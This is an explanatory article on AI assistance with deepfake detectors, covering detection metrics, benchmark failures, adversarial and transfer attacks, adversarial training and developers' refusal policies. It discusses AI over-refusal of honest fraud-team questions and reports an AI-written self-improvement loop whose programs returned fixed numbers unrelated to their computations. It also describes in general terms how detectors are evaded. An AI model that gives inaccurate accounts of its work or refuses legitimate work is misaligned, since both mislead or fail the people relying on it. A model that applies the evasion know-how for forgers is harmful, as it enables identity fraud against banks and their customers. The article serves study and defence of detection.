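# Should AI Models Help Build, Attack and Explain Deepfake Detectors?

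## What is a deepfake detector, and why is help with one a hard case for AI models?

A deepfake detector is a program that estimates how likely it is that AI made or altered an image, a video or a voice recording. Platforms, banks, newsrooms and courts use detectors to catch forgeries. Engineers who build detectors can ask an AI model to help write the code, test the detector and diagnose its mistakes, but people who make forgeries can ask for the same help. The companies that develop these models therefore have to decide which requests about detectors their models should answer.

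Synthetic media means images, video and audio that AI has made or altered. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a survey by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the broader term "synthetic content", which includes text, and applies it only to material that algorithms have generated or "significantly altered". The word "significantly" matters because almost every photograph online has been edited in some way. In *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026) describe a scale that runs from cropping and color correction, through retouched faces and erased objects, to swapped faces and cloned voices. Deciding where ordinary editing ends is partly a matter of judgment.

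A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. Gazis and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any realistic AI-assisted fabrication, including events with no identifiable person in them. Detectors mostly don't distinguish between the two. They look for traces of AI, which don't show whether anyone meant to deceive. The BBC has used AI face-swapping to protect the anonymity of people it interviewed, and told viewers so in captions. A detector would still be correct to flag that footage as synthetic.

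### How a detector reaches a verdict

Developers build most detectors by collecting genuine and synthetic files, labeling each, and training a model, usually a neural network, to give the synthetic files higher scores. The network may pick up on various traces, which Gazis and colleagues sort into families: flaws within a single frame, such as a badly blended edge around a face; movement that is inconsistent from one frame to the next; unusual patterns in an image's fine detail that only a mathematical transform reveals; missing bodily signals, such as the faint color change that a pulse makes in skin; and speech that does not match the lips. Fake examples are common in training but not essential. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) describes a detector, SaySee, that uses text to determine what to look for and genuine images to determine what to ignore.

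Given a new file *x*, the detector returns a score *s(x)*, often read as the probability that the file is synthetic. The score alone settles nothing. Whoever runs the detector picks a threshold *t*, and the detector calls the file synthetic if *s(x)* is above *t*. Two numbers then describe how well it does:

- The detection rate is the share of synthetic files with *s(x)* > *t*.
- The false positive rate is the share of genuine files with *s(x)* > *t*.

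Lowering a detector's threshold can raise the share of synthetic images it catches and the share of genuine images it wrongly flags, but it can't reduce either. One experiment with SaySee compared two thresholds. The first was chosen on labeled images, and the second was lower, set so that only 5% of a reference collection of genuine images scored above it. Across 24 test sets, SaySee caught 88.9% of the synthetic images and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the genuine ones with the first threshold, compared with 91.3% and 4.1% with the lower one. On images gathered "in the wild", the false positive rate rose from 2.5% to 7.6%, above the 5% expected from the reference collection.

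Small differences in these rates can affect thousands of files. Suppose a platform receives a million genuine images and a thousand synthetic ones in a day. At the overall rates above, the higher threshold catches 889 of the fakes and wrongly flags 15,000 genuine images, while the lower threshold catches 913 and wrongly flags 41,000. If the platform deletes whatever it flags, catching 24 more fakes doesn't come close to justifying 26,000 more mistakes. A bank that sees a few hundred applicants a day, and can ask a doubtful one to visit a branch, might prefer the lower threshold.

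The same threshold can also produce very different results in different detectors. *REALIS* (2026), a collection of images for studying why detection is hard, includes a comparison of detectors that all used the common default of 0.5. Three of them flagged fewer than 1% of the genuine images, another flagged 41% to 43%, and another flagged 52% to 59%. Researchers often avoid this problem by reporting AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen synthetic file scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. AUC is useful for ranking detectors because it needs no threshold. But a bank or a platform has to choose a threshold, and the *REALIS* comparison showed that a detector with a high AUC can still miss many fakes at the one it uses.

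Another approach is to attach a provenance mark, which is a watermark or signed record showing where a file came from. A watermark is embedded in the pixels or sound, while a signed record is metadata with a cryptographic signature that lets the recipient check it. Marks can be used to authenticate a genuine photograph as well as to label a synthetic one. But somebody has to add them, and a forger has no reason to. NIST also points out that metadata may be inaccurate, that platforms may strip it, and that reading a watermark always carries some chance of error. As long as most files have no mark, little can be inferred from a missing one. A detector remains useful because it needs no cooperation from the person who made the file, but for the same reason its result is only a probability.

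### Who relies on detectors, and what evasion does to them

On a platform, a high score can send a post to a human reviewer, get it removed, or block it from being posted. Newsrooms rely less on the score. According to Gazis and colleagues, journalists weigh it together with who posted the file first, what its metadata shows and whether independent sources agree. Courts and police also need a record of who handled the file and a method that another examiner can repeat.

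Banks use detectors when customers prove their identity remotely. Liang (2026), in *Hong Kong banks test AI deepfake detection in HKMA sandbox*, reported on trials under the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, the territory's banking regulator, in which Ping An claimed accuracy of over 96% and HSBC tested its fraud defenses. An accuracy figure like that is hard to interpret alone, because a program that approves everybody is 99% accurate if one applicant in a hundred is an impostor.

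Evasion means changing a synthetic file so that a detector classifies it as genuine. The consequences depend on who relies on the result. A platform leaves the fake up, and a bank gives an impostor an account. In a newsroom or a court, a fooled detector may be worse than no detector, because the forgery now has a technical finding in its favor. Detectors can also fail without being attacked. Hany Farid, a professor and a leading specialist in digital manipulation, said in Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) that deepfakes had become good enough to get past tools Farid had built.

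Detectors also do damage when they label real footage as fake. In February 2026 a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an Iranian elementary school and killed more than 150 people, most of them children, and Iran released video as evidence that the missile was American. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* opens with that dispute. If a detector wrongly flags footage of such an event, whoever is responsible has a reason to dismiss the footage. Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage people gain by passing off real evidence as fake.

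A recent fraud case in the Netherlands illustrates the ordinary harm deepfakes do. The Dutch bank ABN AMRO let applicants open an account by submitting photo ID and taking a selfie, which face recognition software checked. A man passed this check with doctored images of his own face, Dutch News reported from a court hearing in March (*Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs*, 2026). Some of the IDs came from people who had answered an advertisement for a flat in Amsterdam. The scheme failed when one application paired a woman's ID with a selfie of a man.

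In June the Amsterdam court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison, six months of it suspended. The court also ordered him to pay the bank a little over €13,000, according to Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026). Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers* (2026) reports that there were 47 accounts and that they were used for, among other things, bank-helpdesk fraud, in which a caller poses as bank staff and talks the victim into moving money.

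The software that failed here was face recognition, which checks whether two faces match, rather than a deepfake detector, which checks whether AI made or altered a picture. So the case is better evidence of the harm detectors are meant to prevent than of what happens when someone defeats one.

In a second case, Spanish police arrested a man who allegedly made 38 attempts to impersonate 30 people in live video identity checks. He was allegedly trying to obtain digital certificates, which people in Spain and other EU countries use for legally recognized electronic signatures. According to SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026), the suspect's software glitched for a moment and the camera caught his real face. No court had ruled on the accusations when the story appeared in August. In both countries the offender's own slip exposed the fraud,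 so the cases that reach the news probably overrepresent careless offenders.

### Three requests and one answer

People ask AI models for three kinds of help with detectors: building one, testing one by attacking it, and explaining why one fails.

Building a deepfake detector is mostly defensive work. A bank might want code that screens selfies, or a newsroom might want a tool for checking incoming video. But forgers can also use a working detector to test a file before releasing it. Detection can even be part of how a generator is trained. In a generative adversarial network, one of the older ways of producing realistic faces, a generator trains alongside a second network that tries to tell its output from real images. The generator improves by using the second network's results to make its images harder to detect.

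Adversarial testing means attacking a detector, with its owner's consent, to find out where it fails, and respectable institutions do it. The evaluation described on NIST's *GenAI* page for deepfakes in 2026 starts with ultra-realistic faces of people who don't exist. The organizers then run adversarial attacks on the images, keeping them realistic to human eyes, to make a benchmark hard enough to show how detectors would cope with a determined opponent. An AI model that refused on principle to help attack detectors couldn't help with that work. But the technical task may look exactly the same when the detector's owner hasn't consented.

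A user who asks for an explanation already has an image and a score, and wants to know why the detector missed it or why the picture looks fake to a careful viewer. A good explanation of a failure also describes the detector's weak spot, even though this kind of request looks milder.

Suppose a user uploads a synthetic portrait that a detector scored as genuine and asks what went wrong. The model answers that the detector seems to rely almost entirely on mismatched lighting between face and background, and that the lighting in this picture matches. An engineer at the company that owns the detector could use this answer to improve it, by collecting more synthetic portraits with consistent lighting and retraining until the detector draws on other traces as well. A forger could use it to learn which flaw to fix and which ones to ignore. The same answer helps both, and the model usually cannot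 check which of them is asking.

Whether the answer is dangerous depends on uplift, meaning what a model's help adds to what the person could have done without it. The comparison here is between defender uplift, which is the improvement the engineer gets, and evasion uplift, which is the improvement the forger gets. Either can be close to zero. A general remark that detectors have trouble with compressed files gives a forger very little, since that information is already in NIST's survey, which anyone can download. A diagnosis of the detector a particular bank uses could help both sides much more. Neither Dutch News nor SC Media mentions any help from an AI assistant in the two fraud cases. The men appear to have managed with existing deepfake tools, so the cases show that the harm is real but not that a chatbot's answer would have added to it.

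### Where a model's answer comes from

A refusal policy is the set of rules and training that determines when a model helps, helps in part, or declines. Companies usually build it in layers, which can conflict.

The usage policy binds users, who agree to it when they open an account. It can forbid fraud or impersonation regardless of how the model would respond. Companies enforce it with warnings and account closures, often after the violation. The policy is of limited help in the lighting example because any wrong would happen later and elsewhere, when somebody sends the improved forgery to a bank.

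A developer's behavior document sets out how its model should respond to requests, including how much weight to give a user's stated purpose, when to ask a question back, and what to decline no matter who asks. The wording differs from company to company, and the differences matter for requests about detectors.

Developers have to train a model to follow what they write in a document. In this safety training, they show the model examples of good replies, or score its own replies and adjust it toward the ones that score well. Training produces tendencies, so the model may answer a question about a missed deepfake but decline the same question worded differently. If the scoring penalizes harmful answers much more heavily than needless refusals, the model will drift toward over-refusal, which means declining requests it should help with. A bank's fraud team would notice this sooner than most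 users, because its honest questions are full of words like "fool" and "bypass".

Finally, many services run filters, which are separate programs that check the user's message before it reaches the model, or the model's reply before it reaches the user. A filter can stop a bad reply that training failed to prevent, but it can also block an exchange that the model would have handled well. Like a deepfake detector, a filter produces a score, uses a threshold that somebody has chosen, and has its own detection rate and false positive rate.

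A model can also give a safe completion, an answer that helps as far as is safe and leaves out the risky detail. In the lighting example, the model might advise the user to retrain on more varied portraits without naming the trace that the detector depends on. That protects against the forger, but the engineer loses the most useful part of the answer. Some companies address this with verified access, which loosens safeguards for users whose identity and purpose they have checked. The bank's engineer could then get the full diagnosis after completing the paperwork, but a student or freelance journalist with an equally honest purpose might never qualify.

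## How and why do detectors fail?

The bank engineer and the forger in the lighting example both want to know why a detector missed one picture. Researchers have already published much of the general answer. Detectors miss fakes from generators that were absent from their training data. They lose accuracy when a platform compresses or resizes a file, and they fail almost completely when someone with a copy of the detector tries to fool it.

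### The fall from benchmark to real use

NIST says that detectors lose 45% to 50% of their performance between academic tests and operational use. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports results that match this range, and Gazis and colleagues attribute the range to that study. Chandra and colleagues collected media from TrueMedia.org, a nonprofit site where journalists, fact-checkers and later the general public could submit suspected deepfakes. They added posts from X that users had flagged as possibly manipulated, and labeled everything by hand, mostly by tracing files back to their sources. The collection contained 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages.

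The researchers then ran three open-source detectors for each kind of media and compared each one's AUC with its AUC on the data used in its original publication. They reported average falls of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. The video figure looks too high, because the AUCs they list for the three video detectors fell from 0.96, 0.87 and 0.95 to 0.63, 0.50 and 0.51, an average fall of about 41%.

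Even so, the drops in AUC are worse than they sound, because a detector that guesses at random scores 0.5. One that starts near 1.0 and loses half is therefore about as good as guessing. The three image detectors ended up between 0.52 and 0.56, only slightly better than chance.

NIST's wording is broader than the evidence supports, though. The detectors behind the figure were free research models, used as released, rather than systems that a bank or platform had deployed. The best commercial products did better, with accuracy of 78% on video, 82% on images and 89% on audio. The audio score may be too high, because the labelers would call some clips fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed. Retraining also helped. After training on 60% of the collection, the best audio detector reached an AUC of 0.92 on the rest. TrueMedia's users also tended to submit files they couldn't judge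 by eye, which makes the collection harder than a platform's ordinary uploads.

Still, none of the 22 commercial models reached 90% accuracy, which Chandra and colleagues took as a minimum for trained human analysts. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites separate audits of commercial tools that found a similar gap.

### Generators the detector never saw

A new generator may leave traces that are fainter than the ones a detector learned in training, or different from them, and then the detector has little evidence to use.

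*AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 published detectors, without retraining, on images from 26 generators dating from 2025 and 2026. Half the test images were genuine, and most detectors were right about half the time, which is about as good as guessing. The errors were lopsided. For example, AIDE, a detector from 2025, correctly identified 99.3% of the genuine images but only 0.1% of the fakes, so a test on genuine images alone would make it look excellent.

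Ding and colleagues then retrained the detectors on 5% of the new images. AIDE's detection rate rose to 88.2%, but it now wrongly flagged 13.9% of the genuine images. Some other detectors barely improved. The training and test images came from the same 26 generators, so these scores don't show how a retrained detector would handle images from a new generator.

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) pairs 271 genuine videos of people speaking in public with 2,420 synthetic counterparts made with seven recent generators. It tests nine detectors trained on FaceForensics++, an older collection of manipulated faces. Their AUCs were 0.76 to 0.94 on another collection of face fakes, but only 0.44 to 0.70 on the new videos. One detector's AUC on clips from the generator Grok Imagine was 0.21, meaning that it usually rated the fakes as more genuine than the real footage.

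The effect of retraining on videos from a single new generator depended on the generator. One raised the best detector's average AUC from 0.76 to 0.82, and its AUC on Google's Veo 3.1, which it had not trained on, from 0.77 to 0.96. Another lowered the average to 0.72.

People did no better. Volunteers who watched the clips without sound recognized 52.6% of the fakes and 76.0% of the genuine videos. They labeled only 25.2% of one generator's clips as fake, about the same rate at which they mislabeled genuine videos. Several detectors did fairly well on that generator, so the traces a detector uses may differ from the flaws a person can see. That difference would matter when someone asks a chatbot why a picture looks wrong.

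Voice detectors vary just as much from one generator to another. In *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a very simple detector on speech from a 2019 benchmark and tested it on 84 English voice generators. It caught 88.8% of the fakes on average, but the rate ranged from 39.2% for one generator to 100% for several others. The tests contained no genuine speech, so they didn't measure false alarms, and a program that flagged every recording would have scored 100%.

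*The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) compares three specialized detectors and three general-purpose AI models on 10,866 AI-generated images from 2023 to 2025. Detection rates fell over those years, while false positive rates stayed fairly steady.

### Traces that belong to one method

Detectors can also learn a cue that only some fakes have. Swapping one face for another leaves a border where the new face meets the old head. A detector trained only on swapped faces may learn to find that border and so miss faces generated entirely from scratch, which don't have one.

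For *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors, most of them on a single family of fakes, such as swapped faces or wholly generated ones. The single-family detectors averaged an AUC of 0.93 on the family they were trained on. All 60 detectors together averaged 0.75 on a mixture of families, and 0.63 when the genuine images also came from a different source.

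Sometimes the trace a detector learns has nothing to do with forgery. If the genuine photographs in a training set are compressed JPEG files and the synthetic images are not, a detector can score very well by recognizing compression. Researchers call this shortcut learning. It is hard to notice because the shortcut works just as well on test images from the same collection. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) notes a compression bias in GenImage, a widely used collection, and compresses all the generated images in its experiments to reduce this bias.

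Pagon and colleagues looked for a related weakness in the benchmarks. They took general-purpose models not trained to find fakes, left them unchanged, and added only a linear classifier on top. On one large video benchmark, this method reached an AUC of 0.885, close to the best specialized detector's 0.898. A high score on that benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a detector has learned anything specific to forgery.

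Detectors also struggle with partial edits, because most of the file is genuine. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, two of the video detectors were much less accurate when only some of the faces in a video were fake. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a photograph submitted as proof that somebody had cleared a fire hazard. An edit had removed two parked vehicles and left the rest of the scene almost untouched.

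Yu and colleagues built their benchmark from 600 AI-made or AI-edited images and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. The images had circulated online, many alongside news claims. On average, ten conventional image detectors caught 27.6% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 11.6% of the genuine photographs. Eight general-purpose AI models, the kind people use as chatbots, caught 51.9% and wrongly flagged 5.6%.

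The general-purpose models have an advantage because they know about the world. Kimi K3 correctly flagged a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because it knew that the sign had survived the wildfire. But some of the models' success depended on the text around a picture. On 126 fakes embedded in posts or collages, GPT-5.6 Sol's detection rate fell from 61.9% to 34.1% when the researchers cropped out everything but the picture. The benchmark also includes only fakes that someone had already exposed or disclosed, and nobody knows how well detectors do on the others.

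### Compression and resizing

Platforms compress and resize most of what people upload. JPEG compression saves space by discarding fine detail that viewers are unlikely to miss, and shrinking an image blends neighboring pixels. Some detectors depend on that fine detail. *TextRich* (2026), a benchmark of AI-generated images that contain text, reports that its best-performing detector lost more accuracy under JPEG compression than under either of two other ordinary kinds of processing.

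Two contests in 2026 asked entrants to build more robust detectors. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, which tested detectors on 1,000 face images, half of them fake, with varying amounts of noise, blur, compression and other damage. The 14 ranked entries had AUCs from 0.92 down to 0.60, although the organizers had supplied damaged images to practice on. The organizers then ran the leading entries on a private test set with one more kind of fake and two more kinds of damage. The winner's AUC stayed at 0.92, while the seventh-placed entry's fell from 0.84 to 0.76.

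The other contest, described in *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026), covered AI-generated images of any subject. It used images from 42 generators and 36 types of alteration, from simple blur to attacks that erase watermarks. It ranked teams by AUC on the altered images, with AUC on clean images as a secondary measure.

Hopf and colleagues point out that this kind of damage can be caused accidentally by processing or deliberately to evade detection, and often you can't tell which from the file alone.

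### Changes computed to flip the verdict

An adversarial attack changes a file deliberately to fool a detector, unlike accidental damage, which lowers accuracy more or less at random. Given a file *x*, the attacker looks for a change *δ* that is small at every pixel but brings the score *s(x + δ)* down to the threshold *t* or below. The picture looks much the same to a person, but the detector now classifies it as genuine.

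How easily someone can find such a change depends on their access. With white-box access, an attacker has the detector itself, including the internal numbers that produce its score. They can use these numbers to calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect the score, then combine thousands of tiny changes that all push it the same way. With black-box access, the attacker can't see inside the detector. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of black-box attack. In one, the attacker sends the detector many files and learns from its scores or verdicts, which is often impractical against a real service. In the other, the attacker builds the attack on a different detector and then tries it on the target.

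White-box attacks nearly always work on undefended detectors. Mamede and colleagues used two standard attacks on 2,000 manipulated images and flipped more than 99% of previously correct verdicts, averaged over their 60 detectors. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) attacked seven image detectors and reduced the AUC of each to 0.05 or less. The usual defense is adversarial training, which has had mixed results.

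These white-box results describe the worst case. Platforms and banks don't normally hand out copies of their detectors, so the practical danger depends largely on whether an attack developed on a different detector also works on theirs.

### Why an attack on one detector may work on another

Detectors built by different people often have a lot in common, because developers rarely train a network from scratch. They usually start from one of a few publicly available models that already process images well and train it further on public collections of fakes. Two detectors with the same starting model or training data can end up relying on similar traces, so a change that hides those traces from one may hide them from the other. Researchers call this transfer, and the surrogate is the detector the attacker uses to develop the attack.

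Mamede and colleagues tested how well attacks built for one detector worked on another, across every pair of their 60 detectors. On average, the attacks transferred poorly, with one flipping 7% of correct verdicts and the other 20%. Both worked much better when the two detectors were similar. For the first attack, sharing the same network design raised the success rate by 22 percentage points. For the second, sharing the same initial training raised it by 21 points, and sharing the same collection of fakes raised it by 19.

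An average can understate how exposed a detector is, because an attacker can use more than one surrogate. Mamede and colleagues also counted an image as successfully attacked if any version of it, from any permitted surrogate, fooled the target. They excluded surrogates with the target's network design or its full set of training fakes, and 64% of the images still met this test. That figure is an upper limit because it assumes the attacker can pick the right version for each image, which usually requires feedback from the target.

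Eddoubi and colleagues took a more direct approach and built each attack against several detectors at once. Attacks on a single detector mostly transferred to others of a similar design. But when they attacked six of their seven detectors together and tested the result on the seventh, its AUC fell to between 0.02 and 0.36, depending on which one they left out. Random noise of the same maximum size did far less damage, so the way the attack was calculated mattered much more than the loss of quality. Results varied on other detectors that were not used to build the attack. One fell from an AUC of 0.93 to 0.34, and another from 0.78 to 0.60.

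Those figures probably overstate what a forger could achieve. The researchers altered both the genuine images and the fakes, and both changes lower AUC, but a forger controls only the fakes. The alterations also measurably distorted the images. Lossy compression might have weakened the attack, but the researchers stored the results without it. However, they also fooled a commercial service. It had rated a well-known fake from 2023 as synthetic with 70% confidence, but after they added changes computed on a different detector, it rated the picture as real with 91% confidence.

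Some detectors instead rebuild an image with part of a generator and check how closely the copy matches the original. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) and *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) both report attacks that transfer between these detectors too. Keeping a detector's design secret makes an attack harder, but it isn't enough protection by itself.

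### What a flag is worth

How much users can trust a detector's flags depends on how common fakes are. Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 uploads, of which 1,000 are fake, and its detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine files. It will flag 900 of the fakes and 9,990 of the 999,000 genuine files, so only about one flag in twelve will be correct.

Now suppose evasion cuts the detection rate to 5%. The detector flags 50 fakes and the same 9,990 genuine files, so about one flag in 200 is correct. In general, the share of correct flags is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of uploads that are fake, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false positive rate. The table applies this formula to two very different values of *p*.

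| Share of uploads that are fake | Detection rate | Fakes flagged | Genuine files flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 50 | 9,990 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 90% | 450,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% |
| 50% | 5% | 25,000 | 5,000 | 83.3% |

The lower two rows use Hany Farid's estimate, reported by CBS News, that half of the content widely viewed online is fake. Flags are much more reliable in these rows, even under evasion. But under evasion the detector misses 475,000 fakes, and nearly half of the files it passes are fake, so a clean result is almost no evidence that a file is real.

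On the platform where fakes are rare, the staff might not notice the evasion. Total flags fall by only about 8%, from 10,890 to 10,040, while the number of fakes caught falls by 94%. Reviewers would see a queue of nearly the same length, still mostly genuine files. To discover the evasion, the platform would have to keep testing the detector on known fakes.

A 1% false positive rate is also optimistic compared with recent benchmark results. At the average rates that Yu and colleagues measured for conventional image detectors, the platform would catch 276 fakes and wrongly flag about 116,000 genuine files. A real platform should do better, because ordinary uploads are probably easier to classify than the images in that benchmark.

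For a moderator, then, a flag is a reason to look more closely. In a newsroom or court, somebody usually already has grounds to doubt the file, so the same flag is stronger evidence that it is fake. But a flag and a pass are both weaker evidence if the person who made the file had the means to evade the detector.

### How much of this is already public

Almost everything about how detectors fail is public, at least in general terms. In 2020, Carlini and Farid published white-box and black-box attacks on fake-image detectors. In 2024, Abdullah and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade detectors by altering what a picture contains, without adding computed noise. The detectors attacked in both studies are now old, but newer ones have the same basic weakness.

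Researchers have also released the images their attacks produced. Eddoubi and colleagues published 216,000 attacked images so that others could test detectors without building an attack. Mamede and colleagues released another 240,000, along with their evaluation code and the results for every pair of detectors. ImageCLEF's *Call for Participation* for 2026 announces a public competition in which entrants generate images and audio that can fool leading detectors, with a separate task to build better detectors.

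Some researchers restrict access to their collections of fakes. Chandra and colleagues worried that forgers might use their data to develop fakes that escape detection, so they share it only with people who can show that they work on detection or at a research institution. Shykula and colleagues require applicants to state their purpose. But the papers themselves are open to anyone.

Much less is public about particular systems in use. An outsider generally won't know which detector a bank runs, what data it was trained on, where the bank set the threshold or which kinds of fake it currently misses. Published attacks also take skill to apply. Eddoubi and colleagues say that generating attacked images takes significant effort and technical knowledge, which is partly why they released ready-made ones. So an AI model could help someone evade detection by diagnosing a private detector or by doing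 technical work they couldn't do alone.

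## Does attacking a detector make it better?

Attacking a detector is a good way to find its weaknesses, but retraining it on the attacked files, known as adversarial training, is a less dependable way to fix them. In the experiments published so far, adversarial training has usually protected detectors well against attacks like those in the training data and much less well against others. This matters to AI developers because the main argument for letting a model write attack code is that the detector's owner will use it to build a better detector.

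### How defenders work, and where AI saves them time

Suppose the bank in the earlier example wants a better detector for selfies. Its engineers collect and label genuine and synthetic selfies. They train a detector on most of the files, then test it on fakes from generators they left out of training. Next they attack it, retrain it using what they learned, and test it again. The last test has to include ordinary files as well as attacked ones, in case retraining has made the detector misclassify files it used to get right.

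A coding agent (an AI model that writes and runs programs with little supervision) can save time at each of these steps. While the engineers gather data, it can write scripts to download, sort and convert files, and check for shortcuts such as differences in compression. It can't reliably supply the labels, because a model that could identify the fake selfies would already be the detector the bank wants.

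*Perception, Verdict, and Evolution* (2026) describes a way to reduce the human work. A detector first trains on images labeled real or fake. It then reviews its own failures, produces better reasoning about them and trains on that reasoning, without further human annotation. The researchers keep each new version only if it does better on the test set. This probably inflates the final score, since they use the same images to choose the version and to grade it.

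Much of the work in training and measuring is getting other people's code to run. Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues tested seven published detectors for *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (2026), and most of the code crashed because of mismatched software libraries. Coding agents are well suited to fixing such problems, but they can't do much about computing time. The team's most elaborate detector took over two weeks to train on a high-end Nvidia chip, and the researchers skipped a fuller comparison that would have taken another six to eight weeks.

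Agents can also carry out the attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents papers describing defenses for image classifiers, along with the defenses' code, and asked them to produce images that defeated each one. One agent beat 75% of simplified exercises but only 13% of the defenses in real research code. The best agent on the real code beat 21%. A later version reported success rates of 87% on the exercises and 37% on the real defenses. The defenses were not designed for deepfake detectors. The agents ran on models that are now well out of date, so current ones would probably do better.

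An AI model's work most needs checking when it repairs a detector. In *MedForge-RSI*, Chen and Feng (2026) let a detector of forged medical scans improve itself without retraining. In each of 20 rounds, it classified 40 labeled images, reviewed its mistakes, and proposed notes for future use and small image-analysis programs. On 4,000 images not used in training, the best configuration raised accuracy from 76.5% to 87.9%. On scans distorted by resizing, printing and recompression, accuracy rose from 59.0% to 70.5%.

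But most of the programs the detector wrote gave no usable reading, and a quarter reported fixed numbers unrelated to what they had computed. The system accepted a change only after testing it on separate images, and Chen and Feng found that this test contributed more to the improvement than any other component. A five-character bug in the scoring program once let every proposed change pass for a day without anyone noticing.

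### Adversarial training when attacker and defender differ

An attacker rarely has the defender's exact detector, so adversarial training needs to help even when the attacker's data and model differ from the defender's. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, a January 2026 study by Serrano, Umlil and Thomas at the defense company Thales, tests whether it does. DUMB is an existing framework for describing such differences, named after dataset sources, model architecture and balance (the mix of genuine and fake files). The researchers kept balance fixed and varied the other two.

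The researchers trained five detectors, dating from 2017 to 2023, on FaceForensics++, the older collection of manipulated faces. They used three attacks. One makes a single calculated change to the image, another makes repeated smaller changes, and the third was designed specifically for deepfake detectors. They then retrained each detector from scratch with 11 kinds of adversarial training, in which attacked images made up a fifth of the training set. These kinds differed in which attacks they included and in whether the researchers built those attacks against the detector's own design or against several designs.

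The table shows the share of attacked images that the detectors misjudged, averaged over the five detectors and three attacks. Familiar images are from FaceForensics++, and unfamiliar ones are from Celeb-DF-v2, a collection made with a different face-swapping method. "Same design" means the attacker developed the attack on a detector of the same design as the target.

| Attacks used in training | Familiar images, same design | Familiar images, different design | Unfamiliar images, same design | Unfamiliar images, different design |
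|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| Single-change attack, built on own design | 31.5% | 37.1% | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| All three, built on own design | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| All three, built on all five designs | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |
| Deepfake-specific attack, built on several designs | 32.2% | 25.9% | 49.5% | 48.9% |

On familiar images, adversarial training on all three attacks, built on all five designs, cut the failure rate from 68.7% to 6.2%, even when the attacker used a different design. On unfamiliar images, detectors did slightly worse with this training than with no adversarial training. The best strategy for those images cut the failure rate only from 55.8% to 48.9%, and training on the single-change attack alone raised it by about ten percentage points. Serrano and colleagues suspect that the detectors had learned the traces of particular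 attacks too closely.

Leaving one attack out of training had a similar but smaller effect. Detectors trained on two attacks and tested on the third misjudged 30% to 36% of familiar images, even with matching designs, compared with 1.1% when training included all three attacks.

Adversarial training barely reduced accuracy on unattacked images. The average AUC on FaceForensics++ was 0.954 before training and between 0.943 and 0.955 afterward, depending on the strategy. On Celeb-DF-v2 it rose slightly, from 0.798 to between 0.817 and 0.829. The harm was therefore confined to attacked images of an unfamiliar kind, which a bank should expect from a forger.

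A failure here is any attacked image that the detector got wrong, so some of the failures on Celeb-DF-v2 may be mistakes the detector would have made without an attack. The attacker's surrogates had also trained on the same collection as the targets, even in the tests with unfamiliar images, and a real attacker might not have that advantage.

*Stop My Dancing! Understanding, Detecting and Attributing Motion-Aware Deepfake Videos* (2026) reports a better result for adversarial training, which protected a video detector more than cleaning up the input did. But the researchers trained the detector on attacks of the same strength as those in the test, so the result provides little evidence of how well it would resist unfamiliar attacks.

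### Speech detectors, and a cheaper fix

Adversarial training can also make a detector worse on ordinary files. In *Training speech deepfake detectors against worst-case filters*, Alavi (2026) studied an attack that passes fake speech through a sound filter computed to fool the detector. Alavi measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes the detector misses equals the share of genuine recordings it wrongly flags. The attack raised a standard detector's equal error rate from 0.5% to 14.0% on a familiar benchmark, and from 11.0% to 37.2% on real-world recordings.

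Alavi retrained the detector against filters that kept adapting to fool it. This cut the error under attack on the familiar benchmark from 14.0% to 6.9%, but raised the error on each of four unattacked test sets by 1.1 to 3.8 percentage points. Averaged over the attack and three of those sets, the detector was no better than before. This first experiment also failed to support its main hypothesis, that adaptive filters would beat random ones.

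A second experiment, with hypotheses and tests again fixed in advance, was more encouraging. On real-world recordings under attack, the error was 28.7% after training with adaptive filters and 36.7% after training with random ones. Training on the wrong kind of attack increased the error on the filtered real-world recordings, from 37.2% for the standard detector to 44.9% for one trained to resist added noise. That was a single, untuned version of noise training, so the result doesn't show that noise training is always harmful.

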